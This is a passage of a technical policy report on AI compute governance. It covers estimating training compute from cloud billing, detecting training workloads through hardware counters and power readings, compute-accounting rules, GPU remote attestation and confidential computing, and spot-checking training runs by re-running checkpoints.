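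Hardware counters come closest to measuring the arithmetic itself, and some providers already collect them. But the standard "GPU utilisation" counter on Nvidia chips gives the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so it can read 100% while the chip does only a third of the arithmetic it is capable of. To estimate training compute, a provider needs more detailed counters, such as those for instructions executed or for activity in the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices.

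### From GPU-hours to training compute

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer performed. A provider can make a theoretical estimate from the chips' advertised speed and the time allocated, or an empirical one from counters, memory traffic and power. Both start from the formula introduced earlier:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

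Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days. The bill comes to 20,000 × 90 × 24, or 43.2 million GPU-hours. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the most the developer could have done with 16-bit numbers is

43.2 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, the estimate falls to about 6.2 × 10^25. The provider can therefore certify the GPU-hours, but it cannot tell from them alone whether the run passed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several American laws and bills. With 16-bit numbers, the run would need about 65% utilisation to reach the threshold, well above the 34% that Heim and colleagues assume for a frontier run and above the 50% in the worked examples of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A regulator that knew the developer used 16-bit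 numbers could reasonably conclude that the run was probably below the threshold.

At the chip's 8-bit speed, the same bill allows about twice as many operations:

| Utilisation | 16-bit operations | 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.6 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 100% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers does not need more operations to train the same model on the same data. It finishes sooner, or trains a larger model for the same cost. If a developer mixes formats within a run, the figure falls between those in the two columns.

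The developer can calculate the figure another way, from the model itself. For a large language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every weight takes part in processing every piece of text,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. For each token, training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and about four more for the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

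The provider can check whether the developer's compute figure is consistent with its billing records, even without knowing the number of parameters or training tokens. For the 20,000 chips above, 6 × 10^25 FLOP implies 39% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, which is plausible. If the developer had reported 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the implied utilisation would be only 13%. Either the run was very inefficient or the chips spent most of their time on something else, and the provider or regulator could ask the developer which.

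Two things complicate this comparison. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so the formula should count only those. If 100 billion of a model's 2 trillion parameters handle each token, counting all of them would overstate the compute twentyfold. Developers also sometimes save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Hardware counters would include this extra third, but the European Commission lets developers leave it out, so a provider's accurate measurement could exceed the figure a developer correctly reports.

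### Telling training from inference

Training includes steps that inference lacks. After each forward pass, the chips run a backward pass and then update the weights, and on a large cluster they also have to exchange gradients. These steps affect power draw, memory use and network traffic, so a provider can look for signs of training without seeing the customer's code.

Heim and colleagues cited early classifiers that distinguished AI jobs with ten different model designs 95% of the time in a data set of more than 3,000 jobs. They warned that researchers had run most of the jobs themselves with fairly uniform software, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two unsolved problems: classifying jobs reliably from the data providers already hold, and doing so when customers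 try to disguise them. Three experiments in 2026 made progress on both.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that identifies whether a chip is training a model from nine of the counters built into Nvidia chips, read once a second. Rahman and Tajdari built it from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200. It was 98.2% accurate, missing about 1% of training and wrongly flagging about 3% of other work. When they tested it on a chip model left out of the data used to build it, accuracy on undisguised jobs stayed above 99%.

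A 3% false-alarm rate is a problem if training is rare. Suppose a provider monitors 1,000 jobs, ten of which are training. The classifier would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the others, so three out of four flagged jobs would not be training. The provider could deal with this by ignoring small customers and asking the large ones what they were doing, as Heim and colleagues suggest. It should not attest to a customer's training based on the classifier alone.

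Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier. In each round they disguised training in new ways, such as slowing the chips, imitating cryptocurrency mining or mixing training with inference, and then taught the classifier to recognise the disguises. It caught every disguise it had been trained on, but its results on unfamiliar ones varied. The hardest to catch came from an evader with a copy of the classifier, who ran training only while the copy put the probability of training below 30% and otherwise switched to other work. Such tactics initially escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained the classifier on similar attacks, it caught between 43% and 87% of those it had not been trained on.

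It did better when training was spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6% of disguised jobs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between chips, which gives the evader more to hide. That would help a provider detect frontier training, but they tested at most eight chips at a time, and a frontier cluster has tens of thousands.

These results are reliable only if nobody has tampered with the counters. A cloud customer that controls only its own software cannot easily change them, but one that rents whole machines and runs its own operating system might be able to. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that anyone with privileged control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 keeps no sealed log of its use. They propose sending the chip timed tasks instead,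 such as multiplying large matrices, and treating slow results as a sign that it is busy with something else. The delay would show that the chip was in use but not that it was training a model, and the tasks use computing time and power.

A meter outside the computer avoids the problem of forged counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of job. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, probably because memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic does.

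They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If the 20,000-chip run slowed by the same amounts, the developer would need between 60 million and 140 million GPU-hours instead of 43.2 million. The run would be harder to recognise from power readings, but the extra GPU-hours would make it easier to notice in the provider's billing records.

Few providers are likely to put a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single power meter for a whole facility. A large training run repeats a cycle of calculating and exchanging corrections about once a second, and power falls by roughly 30% during each exchange. The paper's software tracks this cycle even as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute simulated recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody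 had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to about a third. A provider that stores one power reading per minute can manage its electricity use, but would have to install a faster meter or keep more detailed data to use this method.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training, and only one hid it in most recordings. In that one, the developer varied the amount of work in each cycle so much that no steady rhythm remained. In its strongest form, this hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the software still caught 87% of runs. In a trial with a very small language model, the developer needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. The study's main weakness is that its power data came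 from a mathematical model. The researchers based the training part on published measurements, but they had to construct the inference part themselves and did not check it against real recordings. The false-alarm rate in a working data centre could therefore be quite different.

### Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and mixed clusters

All three experiments treat training and inference as separate activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. Suppose a model generates ten attempts of equal length at a task and trains on the best one. Generating the attempts takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token position, and training on the best one takes six. Generation is inference, so a provider that counted only what looked like training would miss more than three-quarters of the operations used to train the model.

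None of the three studies tested reinforcement learning on a large scale. The closest comparison is a disguise in which Rahman and Tajdari mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference. Their classifier caught only about half of the group that includes this disguise before it was trained on any of them. Once it had been trained on some, it caught at least 87% of the others. A provider could presumably improve its own classifier in the same way, but it would need labelled examples of reinforcement learning from developers, who regard their methods as trade secrets.

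Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a smaller amount of training, has the same backward pass and weight update as a frontier run. A classifier can correctly label it as training even though it uses a tiny fraction of the compute, so the provider also has to estimate the run's size. Some fine-tuning is harder to detect. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains only a small set of added weights, so its update is very short. When Gargiulo and Kulp mixed LoRA with ordinary inference, their improved classifier caught between 48% and 88% of cases, and at least 98% after they added a rule that looked for the brief dip in power. The difficulty of detecting LoRA matters little for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it would matter more for a law about removing a model's safeguards, which can take very little training.

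In a mixed cluster, a developer runs training, experiments and inference on the same rented chips and moves machines between these workloads. The provider's allocation log shows one customer with 20,000 chips throughout. To divide that total among the workloads, the provider would have to use network records to find groups of machines that worked together.

These records could sometimes settle a question that the customer's bill leaves open. Suppose they show that no group in the 90-day rental had more than 7,000 chips or lasted more than 80 days. The largest possible job would then have used 13.4 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 × 10^25 operations even at the chips' full 8-bit speed. The provider could attest that no single job passed 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't know the utilisation, number format or purpose of the work. It could not rule out that one group had saved a partly trained model and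 another had continued training it.

### Which operations count

Even a perfect log of operations would not give a legal figure for training compute, because someone has to decide which operations count toward the model's total. The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests, research that helped only by teaching its staff something, and the training of a larger "teacher" model from which the new one learned.

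Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want a broader count that includes teacher models and abandoned versions. They argue that a narrow rule encourages developers to move work into the exempt categories. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million but left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that had helped to train it. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers count only the end-to-end training run and leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations. They would exempt freely available models and data that somebody else produced, as well as work done purely to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to cut back on safety testing.

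The choice of rule can change the result. The table applies two of the rules to a hypothetical developer that did all its work with one provider. Amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Activity | Amount | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 5.0 | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning, including generated attempts | 2.0 | Counted | Counted |
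| Private synthetic data, including discarded examples | 0.5 | Counted | Counted |
| Teacher model | 3.0 | Left out | Counted |
| Failed run whose results the developer discarded | 1.5 | Left out | Counted |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.2 | Left out | Left out |
| Total | 12.2 | 7.5 | 12.0 |

A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt this model under the first method and cover it under the second. The provider's records would support the total of 12.2 but not how it is divided into rows, because a failed run looks the same as a successful one while it is running. The failed run is also the least certain entry. The European Commission exempts experiments whose only contribution was what people learned from them, but a developer that reused part of the failed model would probably have to count it.

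Casper and colleagues recommend that developers submit itemised accounts with a reason for each exemption and estimate. A provider's attestation would make these accounts much easier to check. The items could not add up to more computation than the rented chips could have performed, and if they added up to far less, the developer would have to explain the difference. The provider could attest to the chips' capacity without taking a position on which activities should count.

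### Runs split between accounts and providers

A developer can also keep each provider's figure low by splitting a run across several providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a method for finding such runs with data that providers already have.

Each provider would sort its customers' jobs using three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of data exchange between machines. It would label a job "training" if all three were above set limits or the customer had declared it as training, and "potentially training" if only one or two were above. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of about 10^24 per job, so that a run split into 50 jobs would still be noticed. The providers would then report the flagged jobs to a central body under coded customer identities.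 That body would add together jobs that followed one another, and simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers watch a customer's rate of computing as well as the total. Seferis and Fist would set a numerical limit on that rate, in operations per second, low enough that anyone staying below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. For 10^26 operations in three years, the limit would be about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, the 16-bit peak of roughly 1,070 H100s.

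A limit this low would catch many customers. At $2 per GPU-hour, 1,070 H100s cost less than $19 million a year, and plenty of companies rent that many to serve chatbots or run scientific simulations. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they expect that fewer than ten providers could host frontier training, but each of those could have hundreds of customers above the limit. Their three measurements would also do little to distinguish a frontier developer's training from its inference, since a large chatbot service can exceed the limits too. The method is better for identifying customers to investigate than for establishing what any of them did.

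The central body also depends on reliable identity checks. If two shell companies rent chips from two providers, it has no reason to add their jobs together unless it knows they have the same owner or can see data passing between them. Clusters that train a model at the same time normally exchange an enormous amount of data, because after every step they have to send each other corrections about as large as the model itself. Researchers have reduced this traffic by a factor of about 500 in small experiments, with models of up to one billion parameters on four servers. Seferis and Fist expect that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a visible and regular pattern in a frontier run. They identify one case their method would miss. If developers could train the parts of a frontier model almost independently and join them at the end, very little traffic would connect the clusters, and each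 provider could truthfully report a job far below the threshold.

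## How chips sign statements about the software they run

Remote attestation relies on a key inside the chip. Billing logs and hardware counters come from systems that the provider or its customer controls, so a regulator using them has to trust that nobody altered them. Cloud customers already use remote attestation to check a rented machine before sending it anything secret. It works with confidential computing, in which jobs run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that the machine's owner should not be able to read or change.

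Engineers designed this technology to protect customers from their cloud provider. A regulator would use it to check both the provider and the customer, so a report would have to prove different things.

### From a built-in key to a signed report

The process uses hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. To make a digital signature, the device uses a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company.

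Nvidia publishes few details of its system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it for the H100 from driver code, patents and the messages that pass between the computer and the GPU. It works roughly like this:

1. Nvidia burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, each piece of firmware (its built-in software) has to carry a valid Nvidia signature before the GPU will run it. The GPU also hashes its firmware and settings. These hashes are called measurements.
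3. The GPU mixes a built-in secret with some of the firmware measurements to create another key, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key. The key from the factory signs a certificate for the new one.
4. A program called the verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which runs from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an online Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
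5. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number it has not used before.
6. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and firmware, all signed with the attestation key.
7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's approved measurements for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means the GPU has failed.
8. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work, and a key server can release secrets such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

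The nonce stops anyone from recording a good report in January and sending it again in March, after changing the software.

The last step gives the customer leverage because a provider that refuses to attest never receives the customer's data. A regulator usually has no secret data to withhold, so a law would have to set some other consequence for a missing or failed report.

### Who does what

Engineers describe these exchanges using the terms of the Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *ENCLAVEX*, 2026). The verifier also needs certificates and approved measurements from somebody it trusts. The table shows who fills these roles in today's commercial use and in a possible regulatory scheme.

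| Role | Developer protecting its weights | Regulator checking a declared job |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine rented from the cloud provider | The same machine |
| Verifier | Software run by the developer or a service it trusts | Software run by the regulator or an independent laboratory |
| Relying party | The developer, which decides whether to send the weights | The regulator, which decides whether to accept the declaration |
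| Source of approved measurements | Chip makers for the firmware, the developer for its own program | Chip makers for the firmware, an independent reviewer for the program |

The two uses differ most in the last row. A developer protecting its weights has no reason to deceive itself about which program it is running, but a developer under investigation might have a reason to deceive the regulator. The regulator therefore could not accept the developer's own list of approved programs.

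The cloud provider has a smaller role than in the schemes described so far. It keeps the machines running and passes on their reports. The regulator doesn't have to trust the provider about what they contain, but it does have to trust the chip maker. Nvidia issues and revokes the certificates and publishes the approved measurements, so if it approved faulty firmware, every GPU running that firmware would pass.

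### A confidential server, step by step

To run in confidential mode, a GPU needs a main processor that can create a confidential virtual machine. This is a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operator cannot read it. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

Suppose Northlight, the Norwegian developer in the earlier example, agrees to run a training program that a regulator has reviewed. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine on an Intel server, and the processor measures the virtual machine's firmware and operating system as they load. A separate protected program signs those measurements with a key certified by Intel. The regulator's verifier checks this signed statement, called a quote, against Intel's certificates.

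Software inside the virtual machine then challenges the GPU and checks its report as described above. The virtual machine and the GPU have also agreed on secret keys, because the connection between them runs through parts of the server that the provider controls. Each side encrypts its data and puts it in a shared area of memory, called a bounce buffer, and the other side copies it out and decrypts it.

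Confidential mode also blocks most of the ways the provider could inspect or control the GPU directly. Gu and colleagues scanned about four million addresses through which a server normally reads an H100's settings. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers asked Nvidia what they were for.

At this point, the regulator knows that genuine chips are running approved firmware and an approved operating system, but not yet whether Northlight is running the approved training program. The GPU's report covers only the GPU's own firmware and settings, and the processor's quote covers what loaded when the virtual machine started. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud jobs, can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. Doing so would not change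 the quote.

The EnclaveX system adds a module to the operating system that hashes the AI program as it runs. A key server inside a TEE checks the hash against a policy the user wrote in advance before releasing the keys the program needs. A regulator could use a similar arrangement if it helped write the policy.

The encryption between processor and GPU also has gaps. Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data take between them. Some routes encrypted the contents but not the information used to manage them, so a hostile operator could follow the pattern of commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. The researchers could not assess the route that Nvidia's CUDA software uses for most of the computing because that software's code is closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia. These weaknesses matter more to a regulator, who wants proof that the program ran exactly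 as written, than to many customers, who mainly want secrecy.

### How much slower the chips run

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight Nvidia B200s. Each job ran twice on the same GPUs and disks, once in a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode and once without either protection.

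| Job | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Inference on one GPU, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Inference with a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference with the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs | 11% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter dense model on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
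| Training the same dense model with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The inference results for four and eight GPUs apply to long answers. When the model wrote only about 256 tokens per request, the slowdown was about 14%.

The GPUs do arithmetic at almost the same speed in either mode, and the delay comes from moving data and instructions. Sending each instruction from the processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of a model's answer, which added more than two milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5 milliseconds. Software that sends the instructions in one bundle avoids most of this delay. In training, the delay comes from encrypting the intermediate results the GPUs exchange during each step, and better software cannot remove it.

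Other measurements support this explanation, although the percentages vary widely. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that serving language models on Nvidia's newer B300 was 13% to 27% slower. Changing one setting recovered more than half of the loss in their main test. They ran most tests only once, so small differences mean little. On an older H200, Schambach and colleagues measured slowdowns of 35% to 63% with a small language model. The slowdown was worst when the model answered one request at a time. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. That figure agrees with the best results but not with those from standard software. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work at Phala. Both are confidential-computing companies, but the papers report poor results as well as good ones.

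Training is the expensive part for a frontier developer. If the 13% slowdown applied to the earlier example of 20,000 chips for 60 days, the run would take nearly eight more days and 3.7 million more GPU-hours, which would cost about $7.5 million at $2 an hour. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the test used a single server and a real cluster would also have to protect data passing between servers.

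### From one server to a training cluster

Nvidia's confidential computing now works on more than one GPU at a time, although its first software for the H100 did not allow this. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that confidential computing was still limited to one GPU, citing an earlier proposal for governance hardware.

Nvidia first added a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight H100s or H200s. It places all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine, and Nvidia says attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. But data sent over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, is not encrypted, so the customer has to trust that nobody has tapped it.

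Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the NVLink connections between them, but in August 2025 NVIDIA still supported confidential mode on only one B200 at a time. In the developer-forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer later reported that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container system now list the B200 for multi-GPU use. Asad and Grunseid confirmed that encrypted NVLink works within a single eight-GPU server, and found that encryption slowed the links by about 10% to 18%.

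Attestation may still not cover how the switches in such a server are set up. Nvidia's container system requires all the GPUs to go to one virtual machine, but Yin and Wang divided a B300 server between customers, giving two confidential virtual machines two GPUs each. Both machines worked, but neither customer could verify the provider's software that set up the switches or the routes it had programmed for their data. A software fault on the host also prevented Yin and Wang from testing computing on all eight GPUs together.

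Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, and Nvidia promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* that the whole rack can run confidentially at close to normal speed. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*, the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing include CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and SpaceXAI. No independent test of a confidential Vera Rubin rack appears to be public. In the summary of their June talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said it is difficult to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system. They also listed an unsolved problem, how to bind the parts together so that nobody can swap one or pass its attestation challenge to a different machine.

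A training cluster is harder still. The 20,000 chips in the example would fill 2,500 servers of eight GPUs, or 278 racks of 72. Normally a GPU in one server can send data straight to the network and on to a GPU in another. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this direct transfer on the B200, so the data have to go through the main processor and its bounce buffers at each end. On the B300, that route carried about 11 gigabytes per second for a single program, instead of 55. They did not measure how much this would slow a job that used several servers.

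A newer standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards exchange encrypted data without the bounce buffers. The processor, GPU and network card must all support it, and Asad and Grunseid did not yet have it on their system. Nvidia has its own method for running confidential jobs on several machines, but Nertney and Gilson's summary includes no results for it.

| Scale | What works now | What is missing |
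|---|---|---|
| One server with eight Hopper GPUs | One confidential virtual machine; attestation of GPUs and switches | Encryption between the GPUs |
| One server with eight Blackwell GPUs | Training and inference with encrypted links | Proof of how the provider set up the switches, at least when customers share them |
| One Vera Rubin rack | Encryption and attestation across the rack, according to Nvidia | Independent tests |
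| A training cluster | Separate reports from each server or rack | Fast protected links between servers, and proof that the machines worked as one system |

Whether a chip can sign these statements also depends on its model. Nvidia introduced confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, so the older A100 does not have it. Google's TPUs don't support it either, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Anthropic trains models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. A law that required signed reports from every chip would exclude much of the hardware developers now use.

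### What a valid report leaves unproved

**The program's behaviour.** A matching hash proves that a machine loaded a particular file, but not that the file does what its name suggests. A program called "training-counter" could skip every tenth operation and still have a valid hash. Somebody has to read the source code, confirm that it produces the approved file, and repeat both checks whenever the developer changes the code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes a similar limit for a program's inputs. A trusted computer can prove that a program took a weather report from a certain website, but not that the report was accurate. A signed report alone therefore cannot prove what data a developer trained on.

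**Other chips.** Each report covers one chip, so valid reports from 20,000 GPUs do not rule out additional GPUs that nobody queried. A dishonest operator could also take a challenge meant for a machine running forbidden software and forward it to one that would pass. The reply would carry the second machine's identity, so the regulator should count distinct chips rather than replies. To find chips that never reported, the regulator would need a list of the chips the provider owns. Ansari thinks a registry that tracks advanced chips from factory to disposal is possible in the near term.

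**Location.** A certificate identifies the chip but does not show where it is. A verifier can get some idea from the time a reply takes, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. If a reply takes *t* seconds, the farthest the machine can be is

distance = ½ × t × 200,000 km per second

If a machine replies to a message in 0.79 milliseconds, it must be within 79 km of the sender. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested this way of locating a machine on a rented B200 GPU, using 169 internet measuring stations at known locations. After they discarded one impossible reading, the remaining readings were consistent with a site within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. An earlier measurement with only 30 stations could not distinguish Sofia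 from Reykjavik.

An operator can delay a reply to make a machine seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer than it is. A fast reply to a station in Tokyo is therefore good evidence that the machine is near Tokyo, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is elsewhere. If the chip takes 10 milliseconds to sign its reply, the possible distance grows by 1,000 km unless the verifier knows the signing time and subtracts it.

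The operator could also place an approved machine near the station and have it respond in place of a chip in another country. Alpay and Alpay propose using small timing differences within each GPU as a physical fingerprint. Their test told two GPUs apart every time, but the two were different models. A regulator would need to distinguish thousands of GPUs of the same model, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research. A chip with its own signing key could identify itself more directly.

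An attestation report describes a machine at the moment it produces the report. Training lasts for weeks, during which chips fail, servers restart and developers change their code. The regulator would need new reports after every restart and a way to show that each part of the run continued from the last. Standard GPU reports also do not count operations, and the H100's ordinary counters can be tampered with. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure counter built into the chip would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough.

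### When the provider owns the machine

Nvidia's security model assumes an attacker who controls the server's operating system, can intercept data on its way to the GPU and can remove the GPU from the machine. According to Gu and colleagues, the model excludes attackers who open the chip's packaging to reach the connections inside. Such an attack would be difficult and might destroy the chip.

The main processor may be easier to attack than the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies from 2022 to 2026 that found flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines. The GPU's protections don't help once an attacker gets into the virtual machine, because the virtual machine controls the GPU and holds the data before sending them to it. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates. But researchers have shown in laboratories that a person with physical access to a server can defeat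 some protections that stop remote attackers, including those for the keys that sign reports.

An attacker who extracted a signing key could keep forging reports until somebody noticed and the chip maker revoked the certificate.

For most customers this risk is small, because a cloud provider caught attacking its own machines would lose their trust. But a regulator has to consider providers that might want to deceive it. A provider is well placed to carry out a physical attack because it owns the servers, employs the technicians and can work on a machine for months unseen. A company such as Google, attesting to its own laboratory's work, would have more reason to do this than an independent provider, which would be taking a large risk to help one customer.

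Ansari judges that today's commercial attestation still falls well short of a system that could resist a government with physical access to the chips. Since no chip can be made impossible to break into, the proposed standard is that tampering should leave evidence, as in inspections of nuclear sites. Inspectors would then have to visit the data centre, which Ansari considers feasible today but labour-intensive. They could also count the GPUs and look for any that had never sent a report.

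## Checking claims about training and use

A chip's signed report can show which software the chip loaded, but regulators usually want to know how the developer trained the model and on what data, how the model did on a safety test, and whether the public is using the version that passed. A cloud provider sees only chips and traffic, so it can't answer these questions from its own records. Researchers have proposed ways for an outside verifier to check the developer's answers without repeating all the work. The verifier could be a regulator, an auditor or a laboratory that both sides trust. All of these methods need records or files that normally only the developer has.

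### Re-running parts of a training run

A verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that would cost as much as the original. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested that regulators adapt a cheaper method, called proof of learning, which researchers had designed to settle disputes over who owns a model. The developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and the verifier repeats only the training between a few of them.

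Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, set out a version with these steps:

1. The developer posts the model's design, data and settings on a public ledger before training starts.
2. It divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves the starting checkpoint, the order of the data and the final weights.
3. At regular intervals it combines the hashes of these files into a single hash and posts that too, so that it cannot change the files later without being caught.
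4. A random number that did not exist before the posting determines which segments the verifier will check.
5. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the segment and compares its result with the developer's. Rounding errors differ slightly between machines, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

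1 − (1 − f)^k

| False segments | 10 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The length of the run hardly affects these figures, as long as the run has many more segments than the verifier checks. In the earlier example of 20,000 H100s rented for 90 days, the developer could divide the run into 10,000 segments of 13 minutes. Checking 100 of them would take 1% of the original computing, which is 432,000 GPU-hours, or about $860,000 at $2 an hour.

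The formula assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. Random checks also give little protection against a developer that cheats rarely. If the developer secretly used forbidden data in three of the 10,000 segments, 100 random checks would have only a 3% chance of finding one of them. The developer must also not know when the checks are over, or it could cheat for the rest of the run without being caught.

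Shorter segments take less computation to repeat but require more checkpoints. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme, leaves this choice to whoever sets it up. At about 12 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a 500-billion-parameter model takes up 6 terabytes, and 10,000 would take up 60,000 terabytes. Nguyen and colleagues let the developer delete undrawn segments after each pass through the training data, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A large language model may be trained on most of its data only once, so its developer would need to post hashes and draw segments more often.

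Nguyen and colleagues tested 2,700 training runs of three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They combined the spot checks with a statistical test of the developer's training logs. The combined method wrongly rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. The statistical test could detect strong tampering that affected every training step, but only re-running segments of training caught invented runs that copied genuine statistics.

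The whole procedure cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trained its own reference model. A regulator could not afford that for a frontier model, but it could still use the spot checks.

The verifier would need hardware similar to the developer's, which the cloud provider could rent to it. The provider's allocation log would also be useful evidence, because a developer could not credibly claim that a segment ran on 20,000 chips on a day when the provider had allocated the developer only 5,000.

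Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace re-running. They let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights, but they are extremely slow for large models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the computation needed for a training proof by covering a single forward pass, however many steps the training took. The proof certifies only the outcome of the training, so a regulator could not use it to check how much computing the developer had used.

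### Checking the training data

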